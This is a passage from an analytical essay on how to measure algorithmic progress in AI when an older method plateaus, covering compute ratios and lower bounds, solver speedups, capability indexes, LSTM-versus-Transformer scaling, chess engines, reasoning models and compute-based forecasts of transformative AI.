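If the old method's largest run misses the target, the gain must exceed that run's compute divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the target. Suppose the largest old run used 10,000 units and had an error of 23.3%, missing the 17% target, while the new method reaches the target with 742 units. The gain is then more than 10,000/742, or about 13. This bound holds whether the true gain is 14, a billion or undefined.

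The bound depends as much on how far researchers have scaled the old method as on how good the new one is. If they had stopped at 100 units, they could conclude only that the gain was more than 0.13. After a breakthrough, they have little reason to keep scaling the old method, which is partly why the bound for AlexNet over the deep Fisher network is still only between 0.07 and 1.1.

A lower bound can still rise without new runs of the old method, because later methods reach the target with less compute. If the 44-fold saving over AlexNet by 2019 also holds for the 2010 test images, the lower bound on the best 2019 network's gain over the deep Fisher network is somewhere between about 3 and 50.

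The bound also assumes that the old run was well tuned, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their LSTMs may not have been. They found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and think that searching the training settings thoroughly at every size might improve the results.

### Chaining through an intermediate method

Researchers can also cross the gap in two steps, using a method whose range overlaps with both of the others. Suppose an intermediate method has an error of

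0.14 + 0.30 · x^(−0.25).

The intermediate method's error floor is 14%, so it can reach the 17% target, using 10,000 units of compute. The new method needs 742 units, a gain of 13.5. We have to compare the old and intermediate methods at an easier target that both can reach. At 25% error, the old method needs 558 units and the intermediate one 55, a gain of 10.1. Multiplying the two gains gives about 136.

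If the link is at 23% instead, the old method needs 21,700 units and the intermediate one needs 123, so the gain for that step is 176 and the total is about 2,370. The same three curves give a total of 11 with a link at 40% and more than 3 million with a link at 22.1%.

To see what goes wrong, let a be the error at the link and t the target. The chained gain is

[C_old(a) / C_mid(a)] × [C_mid(t) / C_new(t)],

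where C_mid is the intermediate method's compute. If a and t are equal, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the ordinary ratio. Otherwise the formula replaces the old method's missing requirement with C_old(a) × C_mid(t)/C_mid(a). In other words, it assumes that improving from a to t would multiply the old method's compute by the same factor as the intermediate method's. With the link at 25%, that factor is 181, so the old method would supposedly reach 17% with about 100,000 units. In fact its error with that much compute is 22.6%.

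So a chain is exact when every step uses the same target accuracy. The bound for the 2019 network above comes from such a chain, since both steps use AlexNet's accuracy. When the targets differ, the result is reliable only if each step's gain stays about the same across those targets.

Multiplying gains can give the wrong total even at a single target if researchers measured each improvement separately. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual gains that separate an LSTM from a modern Transformer, they got 21.7, but a direct comparison of the two at the same loss gave 7.9. For four of the later changes to the Transformer, the product was 3.55, but the measured combined gain was only 1.33. They attribute the gap to how the parts of a system suit each other. A modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T, so swapping one part at a time makes each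 part look more important than it was.

### Solvers that run out of time

Integer programming researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. In an integer program, the goal is to find the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints, where some quantities, such as the number of trucks on a route, must be whole numbers. A solver searches until it proves that no better plan exists. Newer solvers finish many problems that older ones never finish in the time allowed, so the ratio of running times can't be calculated for those problems because the older solver has no finishing time.

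Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, ran twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX on identical machines. The test set had 1,892 problems from industry and universities, and each run had a time limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. He compared each version with the next on the problems that at least one of the two had solved, and counted an unsolved problem as 30,000 seconds. He took the geometric mean of the time ratios for each pair and multiplied these means to get a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold. Later versions of another solver, Gurobi, added a factor of 16.2. Hernandez and Brown plot the total as a 500,000-fold speedup over 20 years, with hardware held fixed.

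Counting an unsolved problem as 30,000 seconds treats a lower bound as a measurement. If the new version takes 3 seconds, the recorded speedup is 10,000, no matter how much longer than 30,000 seconds the old version would have needed. Hernandez and Brown note that this makes the older, weaker solvers look better than they were, and conclude that the overall estimate is conservative. They also caution that Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi and had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

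However, chaining may have inflated Bixby's figure. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, cite a study by Lodi that compared the first and last of the same CPLEX versions directly, on 1,734 problems. The average speedup was 67.9, about 1/400 of Bixby's figure. The test sets differed, but a small invented example shows how chaining could explain much of the gap.

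| Problem | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Q | unsolved | unsolved | 300 seconds |

Between versions 1 and 2, only problem P counts, because neither version solved Q, and the speedup is 100. Between versions 2 and 3, P does not improve and Q drops from 30,000 seconds to 300, so the geometric mean speedup is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives 100 × 10 = 1,000, but comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives 100 for each problem. If both problems had counted at every step, multiplying the steps would also have given 100. Bixby's method leaves out a problem until some version solves it, so the early averages omit many problems on which the solvers had not yet improved. The 500,000-fold figure may therefore be too high or too low.

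A heavier penalty for unsolved problems changes the result again. Gurobi reports that its latest version is 92 times as fast as version 1.1, counting each unsolved problem as ten times the time limit. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, each failure counts as 100,000 seconds. If an old version left half the problems unsolved and the new one solved them all, the tenfold penalty would raise the average speedup by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

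Koch and colleagues explain that "any speed-up factor can be attained" by adding problems that the old solvers can't solve and allowing more time, so they report these problems separately. From about 2001 to 2020, better algorithms made integer programming around 50 times faster on the problems that allow a comparison. No old solver could solve a further 149 problems in a standard test set within 24 hours. For these, they report the new solvers' times without computing a ratio.

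A finite speedup can leave out the most important advance, as it does for one very large problem from the same study. The problem was a linear program, a simpler type with no whole-number requirement, and no software could solve it when its makers published it in January 2008. The first solution, in April 2009, took 139 days of computing. Later software and a larger machine cut this to 16.5 hours, a 200-fold speedup. That figure excludes the earlier step from unsolvable to solved, which Koch and colleagues describe as "infinite progress in the first year".

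According to Koch and colleagues, old solvers could solve nearly all of today's linear programs if given enough time, except for some that are too big. The missing running time is therefore usually large but finite, though nobody has measured it. In image classification, Fisher vectors may never reach the newer method's accuracy, however much compute they are given.

Counting solved problems doesn't require times for the unsolved ones. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap challenge" for solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, which suggests that software and hardware contributed about equally. The same test would work for image classifiers. If an old method with 1,000 times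 the compute still scored below the new one, the gain at the new method's accuracy would be more than 1,000.

For algorithms that give exact answers, researchers can calculate how many steps the old method needs without running it. In *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms for more than a hundred standard problems by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. The improvement in detecting cycles, for example, is 16-fold for an input of size 100 and about 4 million-fold for one of size 100 million. They therefore report the median rate of progress separately for each input size, at 6% a year for inputs of a thousand, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. In 7% of cases, a new algorithm replaced exponential growth with much slower growth, and they left these off one chart because the change was too large to plot. Even these ratios are finite,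 because the old algorithm would eventually finish.

### Goods that had no earlier price

Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem with new products. A price index compares what the same goods cost in two years, but smartphones had no price in 1990 because nobody could buy one. One common solution is to add a product to the index only after it has been on sale for two periods. The index then includes later price cuts but not what buyers gained when the product first appeared. Measuring efficiency from AlexNet onwards likewise includes later gains but not the gain from AlexNet itself.

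In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed giving a product a reservation price for the period before it exists, meaning the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. To consumers, a product that costs too much for anyone to buy is the same as one that doesn't exist. Suppose people buy 100 units of a new product at $10 each, and 10 fewer for every dollar added to the price. Sales reach zero at $20, so a price index can treat the product's arrival as a price cut from $20 to $10.

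The reservation price is an extrapolation, because nobody observes sales near the price at which they stop. If each 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 5%, however high the price already is, sales shrink towards zero but never reach it, so no finite reservation price exists. The benefit to buyers, meaning the total they would have paid above the actual price, is still finite. If sales are A · p^(−5), where p is the price and A is a constant, the benefit is a quarter of what buyers spend on the product, or $25 on spending of $100.

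Likewise, the old method's compute requirement at a 17% error is infinite, but at 742 units of compute the new method improves accuracy by 7.8 points. Both gains are finite because they measure the benefit at the actual price or amount of compute. Unlike the economist's gain, which can be expressed in dollars, a gain in accuracy has no natural unit of value.

### A common capability scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index grew out of the *Rosetta Stone* paper's combined score and uses a technique from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each test b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

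1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

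A computer program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests. The index relies on many of these indirect links, so the tests need enough models in common. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes provide little information about a model's capability. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

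The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100% on every test. The *Rosetta Stone* paper notes that mistakes in a test can keep scores below that. For example, if 5% of the answers in ARC-AGI's key were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score about 95%. The formula converts that score to a capability of about 159, however much better the model really was. Harder tests can correct this if they don't have the same flaw.

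The index doesn't rely on any assumption about training compute, so if larger versions of a method stopped improving, their scores would level off. A plateau becomes a problem only when someone converts capability back into compute. The *Rosetta Stone* paper does this by treating capability as linear in the logarithm of compute, although it mentions that the true relationship might not be linear.

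The invented curves show how misleading the straight line can be. If the images are the only test, with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the old method's capability is 0.75 with 10 units of compute and 0.99 with 100, and it never exceeds 1.27. An error of 17% corresponds to a capability of 1.59, so the old method never reaches it. Yet a straight line through the runs at 10 and 100 units reaches 1.59 at about 29,000 units, which implies a gain of 39. A line through the runs at 1,000 and 10,000 units implies a gain of about 6 million.

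Capability scores are also hard to interpret by themselves. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless and only comparisons between models count. A model's score can also shift when new results are added, even if its own data have not changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) says that the index can combine many tests because it isn't tied to any outside measure, but that this makes it harder to interpret. To give the scores more meaning, the *Rosetta Stone* paper relates them to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among the models used to check the relationship.

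Finally, a single score can hide differences between skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding test than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that involves images. A single score would be even less informative for the image classifiers of 2012, which did only one kind of task.

### Publishing both curves

Instead of choosing a single number, researchers can publish the error of both methods at every amount of compute they tried. Readers can then calculate the compute ratio at any shared accuracy, the difference in error at any shared compute, and a lower bound on the ratio for any target the old method missed. Hernandez and Brown plot their networks this way and find that some, such as GoogLeNet, are more accurate than others, such as AlexNet, at every amount of training compute. In the invented example, the old method is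 ahead below 17 units of compute and the new one is ahead above that, which a single ratio would not show.

The curves need to show the best result for each amount of compute, and the model size that achieves it may vary. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and fitted their scaling laws only to the points that no other run of the same design had beaten with equal or less compute. Marking where the measured runs end and the extrapolation begins also helps.

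Two curves are harder to use than one number because a forecaster who wants to multiply algorithmic progress by hardware growth has to choose a point on them. The table shows what each choice involves.

| Measure | What it answers | What it needs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio within the overlap range | How much compute does the new method save at an accuracy both can reach? | Runs of both methods that reach the same accuracy | It can be below 1 at easy targets and enormous near the old method's floor |
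| Accuracy difference at equal compute | How much better is the new method for the same compute? | Runs of both methods with the same compute | It changes with the compute chosen, and equal numbers of points can differ in importance |
| Lower bound | What is the least the gain could be? | A well-tuned old run that missed the target | It may be low only because nobody trained a larger old system |
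| Ratio with capped times | How much faster is the new method if every failure counts as a fixed time? | A time limit and a fixed set of problems | The limit, the penalty and the choice of problems can produce almost any result |
| Chained ratio | What is the total gain if each step's gain holds at every target? | An intermediate method that overlaps with both | The total depends on where the links are, and can be finite when the true gain is undefined |
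| Capability scale | How far apart are the methods across many tests? | Many tests with enough models in common | The units have no fixed meaning, and converting them to compute can hide a plateau |
| Both curves | How do the methods compare at every scale tried? | Well-tuned runs of both methods at many scales | Lines drawn beyond the data can look like measurements |

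## Do later transitions show the same plateau?

No later transition gives good evidence that the older method's error leveled off above the newer method's. In chess, an old program caught up with a newer one when it had about 32 times as much compute. Older designs for language models improved more slowly than newer ones, but nobody has trained them at a large enough scale to see whether they level off.

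### LSTMs and Transformers

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The summary discards information, as hand-designed features do, so LSTMs plausibly have a higher error floor. But a larger LSTM carries a larger summary, so the floor may fall as the network grows.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text. They also trained a "Retro" Transformer that lacked four refinements made since the original 2017 design. For each design, they took the best runs from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 from the loss, and fitted a power law to the rest. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Most of the difference in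 slope therefore came from replacing the LSTM rather than from the later refinements.

The two power laws show how the gain grows. Let C be the LSTM's compute and C/f the compute with which a modern Transformer reaches the same loss. With a common floor,

A_L · C^(−0.067) = A_T · (C/f)^(−0.093),

where A_L and A_T are constants. Solving for f shows that it is proportional to C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain.

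| Point of comparison | Newer method | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | Modern Transformer | 7.9 |
| Loss of 4.4 | Modern Transformer | 29 |
| Compute of 2017 | Modern Transformer | about 77 |
| Compute of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) | Early Transformer recipe | 352 |

The early recipe in the last row is the Retro Transformer with an older rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Replacing that rule adds a factor of 3.7 at the compute of 2023, and innovations whose benefit does not depend on scale add 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. (Commentary often quotes the first version of the paper. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, for example, gives 91 for 2017, where the revised version has 77.)

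The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, and the last one goes far beyond the data. At 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM run used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a fifth of AlexNet's training compute and a hundred-thousandth of the compute of 2023. In their widest test, Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the constants A_L and A_T unchanged. The total gain then ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. That range overstates the uncertainty, because the altered curves no longer pass through the measured losses. But even the narrower test, which keeps the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives a more than 70-fold range.

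Both tests keep the assumption of a shared loss floor, and runs this small could hardly have revealed a separate one for the LSTM. On the fitted curve, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP has a loss of about 4.8, which is 2.9 above the assumed floor. If the LSTM's real floor were 3.0, a curve with that floor could match the published one at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP and differ from it by only about 0.02 in between. The LSTM results probably scatter around their fitted curve by at least that much.

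The choice between these two floors matters a great deal at larger scales. The fitted curve for the modern Transformer gives a loss of about 2.7 at 2023 levels of compute. An LSTM with a floor of 1.9 would need something like 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that, while one with a floor of 3.0 could not match it with any amount of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues let the floor vary, they capped it at 2.2, so their check could not have found a floor of 3.0.

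Some care went into giving the LSTM a fair trial. Networks with two LSTM layers did worse than networks with one at every size, and in a small test, removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The dropout result also shows how much the settings recommended for older, smaller datasets could have held the LSTM back.

### When a recipe stops working

An older method can also fail because nobody can train it at the necessary size. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small language models on each combination. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better model recipes only 3.7. (They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different training texts are not comparable.)

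Patel and Han think work on model design contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, and they don't conclude that it mattered less. As models grow, the adjustments made during training can become extremely large or shrink to almost nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes too slow to finish. Much of the research on model design has removed such obstacles.

So an old recipe's fitted curve may reach the target even though no real run can. Gundlach and colleagues found a small example when they trained Transformers with stochastic gradient descent, an older way of adjusting the parameters. It was nearly impossible to scale up with more than 128 text sequences in each training step. This was a failure of stability, which better settings might fix, and isn't evidence for or against an error floor. But whether the obstacle is instability or an error floor, we still don't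 know how much compute the old recipe needs.

### Progress compared with what?

If a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine training the same design of Transformer with more compute each year. The design is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Its gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over ordinary Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of 2, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

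This example includes no new methods. The 63% comes entirely from larger training runs, which move the comparison to losses where LSTMs are less and less efficient. A steady trend measured against an old method therefore doesn't show that today's methods are improving.

The figure of zero depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being the same at every scale, and Forethought cites two studies that contradict this. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain rises with compute. If the studies are right, progress measured against ordinary Transformers would be slower than against LSTMs, but not zero.

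Even comparisons between consecutive years have this problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the gain is about 3.3. If the company instead used the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, so the gain would be 2.5. Both figures correctly measure the same year of research, but at different amounts of compute.

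A plateau is the extreme case of this dependence. If LSTMs levelled off at a loss of 3.0, the gain over them would rise sharply as Transformers approached that loss, then become undefined. The gain over an ordinary Transformer could stay steady over the same years. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates for image classifiers behave this way near their formula's ceiling.

### Chess engines

Old chess programs still run on new computers, so researchers can directly measure how much compute they need during play, as opposed to training, to reach a given strength. The Elo scale measures strength, and a 200-point lead predicts that the stronger program will score about 76% of the points in a match.

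*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of the chess program Stockfish. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Unlike most of the ratios for language models, this one comes from giving the older version more compute until it caught up.

Eight times as much compute, roughly the improvement in good desktop processors over those years, raised the old version's rating by 189 points, or 63 points per doubling. The two versions are 379 points apart on an independent rating list. If five doublings (a factor of 32) closed that gap, each added about 76 points on average, so the gains show no sign of flattening. But these figures come from different kinds of matches, and tests by Stockfish's own developers put the gap at 631 points, so a modest change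 in the gain per doubling could go unnoticed. Hippke also tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

In an earlier experiment covering a wider range, Hippke (2020, *Measuring hardware overhang*) ran a 2016 version of Stockfish with less and less compute to imitate older machines. Its rating was about 3,400 at 100 billion instructions per second and about 2,850 at 68 million. The average gain was around 52 points per doubling over more than ten doublings, and gains per doubling were larger in the upper part of the range.

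The lower figure was the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. With the newer algorithm, a desktop computer from 1994 could have reached that level. Hippke puts the overall gain over older programs at 100 to 1,000 times. The gain shrinks on very slow machines, where no algorithm can do much, so it depends on scale in chess as well.

A third comparison produced no ratio. Hippke played Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on the same hardware, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. From the two programs' published ratings, Hippke expected one draw in about 2,200 games. The gap was therefore too wide to measure in 1,000 games, and the losses are not evidence of a hard limit. Weakening Stockfish until the match was even would have measured how little compute the new program needs to match Rebel, which is a different quantity.

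In principle, Rebel needs only a finite amount of compute, because exhaustive search would eventually play chess perfectly, as it would Go, if the program's memory and search depth had no fixed limit. Chess therefore can't show the kind of plateau that hand-designed image features may have.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models come closest to the break of 2012, because they quickly succeeded at tasks on which earlier language models had scored close to zero. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text.

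A figure like this assumes that conventional models would reach the reasoning model's score with enough training compute. It also leaves out the extra compute a reasoning model uses for every answer, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as substantial.

The size of the gain also depends on how performance is measured. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. Reinforcement learning therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of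 1 when performance is measured by pretraining loss, but a large gain when it is measured by capability, and it is unknown whether that gain is finite.

ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a program must infer a rule from a few coloured grids, seems at first to show a plateau. François Chollet, who designed it, reported in December 2024 that scores had risen only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, despite a large increase in scale. A preview version of o3 scored 75.7%.

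But a smooth curve without a floor would also produce low scores at every scale tested. The formula for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives expected ARC-AGI scores of 2% and 68% for capabilities of 127 and 149, fairly close to what GPT-4o and the preview of o3 achieved. (This is not an independent test, because the index is partly based on ARC-AGI results.) Models can improve steadily for years while their scores on a hard test barely move, so we can't tell from the scores of 0% and 5% whether a much larger conventional model would have solved the puzzles.

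Scores on the later versions of the test rose quickly from near zero. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both results. These newer models differ from their predecessors in training methods as well as compute, so we can't infer from their scores what the older training methods could have achieved with more compute.

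A constant factor of ten also fits the later data poorly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines four measures of progress since 2023, and on three of them a separate straight line for reasoning models fit best. These models made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single multiplier might capture the jump, but not the widening gap that follows from the faster trend.

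Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning works better on larger models. A model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes, and Forethought mentions several studies in which small models levelled off much lower than large ones. This is the reverse of the 2012 question, because here the new method plateaus when the underlying model is too small. Nobody has published a curve of the gain from reinforcement learning against compute, and Forethought considers the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

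### The loss record of 2026

OpenAI's published loss record shows a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall, which might look like an old method reaching its lowest possible loss and a new one going below it. The record gives each model's log-perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

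According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. These values correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. This is a plateau over time, whereas an error floor is a limit that remains as compute grows. To tell whether the older recipe had levelled off, one would need to know how much compute each model used. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the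 steep fall came when the company solved those problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute that it had been unable to exploit. This is a guess from public information, but it would explain both the plateau and the steep fall without an error floor.

The measurements may also distort the curve's shape. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new system divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, the average loss per token rises by about 11% even when the model predicts the code equally well, so progress just after GPT-4 would look smaller than it was. The set of test code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape could be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

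To convert the faster fall, which Cotra and Denain put at about seven times the earlier rate, into a compute multiplier, we would first need the scaling curve of an older recipe, which we don't have. If GPT-4's recipe follows a power law with an exponent of 0.093, the value that Gundlach and colleagues found for small Transformers on web text, the compute it would need to get from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the curve's floor.

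| Assumed floor of GPT-4's recipe | Compute needed to reach 0.76 (GPT-4 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 7 |
| 0.5 | about 130 |
| 0.6 | about 1,200 |
| 0.7 | about 700,000 |
| 0.76 or higher | no finite amount |

With real scaling runs, one could fit a different exponent for each floor, which would probably narrow the range. OpenAI may well have such runs, but the published record has only one point per model. The newer models show that the code is predictable enough for a loss of 0.76, but GPT-4's recipe may still have been unable to reach it.

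The newer models' compute is also missing. Suppose GPT-4's recipe needed 130 times GPT-4's compute to match a newer model. The compute-equivalent gain would be 6.5 if the newer model used 20 times GPT-4's compute, but only 1.3 if it used 100 times. Raschka says he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that data, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

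Even a reliable multiplier for loss would not carry over to capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined open-weight reasoning models and found that capability among those with the same pretraining loss still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The broader capability indexes don't show the sharp break of early 2026 either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from the evaluation group METR that models differ in how well they use a longer output. If so, two models with the same loss could need very different amounts of training compute to reach the same score.

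## Can forecasts carry a compute requirement from one paradigm to the next?

A forecaster can carry a compute requirement into a new paradigm only by assuming how much more efficient the new paradigm will be. The best-known forecasts of advanced AI estimate how much compute would be enough with today's methods, then lower that figure each year as algorithms improve. If no amount would be enough with today's methods, this approach has no starting figure. Two influential forecasts put the probability of something close to this at 10% and 4%.

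### From a requirement to a date

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much training compute transformative AI (TAI) would need with the algorithms of 2020. Transformative AI here means AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast. For most of her scenarios she uses the formula

training compute = F × H × N.

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central estimate is 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. N is the number of these stretches that training requires, and it grows with the number of parameters. If N is 10¹³, for example, the total is 10²⁹ FLOP with a horizon of one second and about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP with a horizon of one year. Cotra calls the horizon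 her biggest source of uncertainty.

She spreads her probability over six hypotheses, which she calls biological anchors, and adds a seventh possibility that the compute requirement is higher than all six predict.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Compute a human brain uses while growing up, adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
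| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with horizons of hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with horizons of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | Compute in all nervous systems over a billion years, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

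Cotra turns the compute requirement into a date by estimating when someone could afford it, given trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022), this gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) builds on Cotra's estimates to ask how quickly AI would go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. He measures progress in effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which one system needs 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and a stronger one needs 10³⁶. Spending grows continuously at 30% a year, while compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%. These rates add up to 110%, so the millionfold increase takes ln(10⁶)/1.1,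 or about 13 years. Without the algorithmic gains, it would take about 20 years.

The algorithmic term represents every improvement by dividing the compute requirement. This works for GoogLeNet, which needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, but not for a new method that succeeds where the old one would have failed at any scale.

### What if no amount is enough?

Cotra distinguishes two reasons why transformative AI might need more compute than her long-horizon hypothesis predicts. The first is that her quantities may be too small, in which case current methods would work at a larger scale. The second is that current training methods may be fundamentally limited, because they would get stuck on poor solutions even if a good one existed among the network's possible settings. The compute requirement is finite in the first case and could be infinite in the second, but her calculation does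 not separate them. In either case, she assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if the requirement exceeds the evolution estimate.

She considers 25% a defensible probability for this outcome but does not see how anyone could defend 50%. Her main reason is that machine learning has already made substantial progress on skills that evolution selected for, such as recognising objects, with far less compute than evolution used. She adds that natural selection was wasteful, and that nobody has good reason to be confident that a training run almost 20 orders of magnitude beyond today's compute budgets would fail.

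Object recognition supports only part of this argument. AlexNet showed that some method could recognise objects with a modest amount of compute, but researchers had to change methods to find that out. AlexNet's success is not evidence that the methods of any particular year would be enough.

Cotra calls the assumption about this century somewhat conservative. Applied to 2011, the same rule would imply that if hand-designed features could not reach AlexNet's accuracy with any plausible amount of compute, no method would reach it for 89 years.

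Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough for human-level AI in 2020, if experts had two to five years to experiment with it. In his framework, developers get there by improving and scaling up current approaches, without discovering a new paradigm. His simulations include a 4% chance that the requirement exceeds the evolution estimate, down from Cotra's 10%. In more than a tenth of the runs, AI cannot automate all cognitive work before 2100. His main results on the speed of the transition exclude these runs, so they describe what happens if the current paradigm succeeds in time.

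### A forecast from 2011

Suppose a forecaster in 2011 wanted to predict when top-5 accuracy on the 2010 test images would reach 83%, knowing only the results for hand-designed features. The best system, from Xerox, had reached 74.3% with roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP. Xerox reported that ten times as many training passes added one or two points.

The target was 8.7 points away. If each tenfold increase in compute added two points, reaching it would take 4.35 such increases, or about 22,000 times as much compute. If each added one point, it would take about 500 million times as much. The requirement would therefore be between 2 × 10²⁰ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

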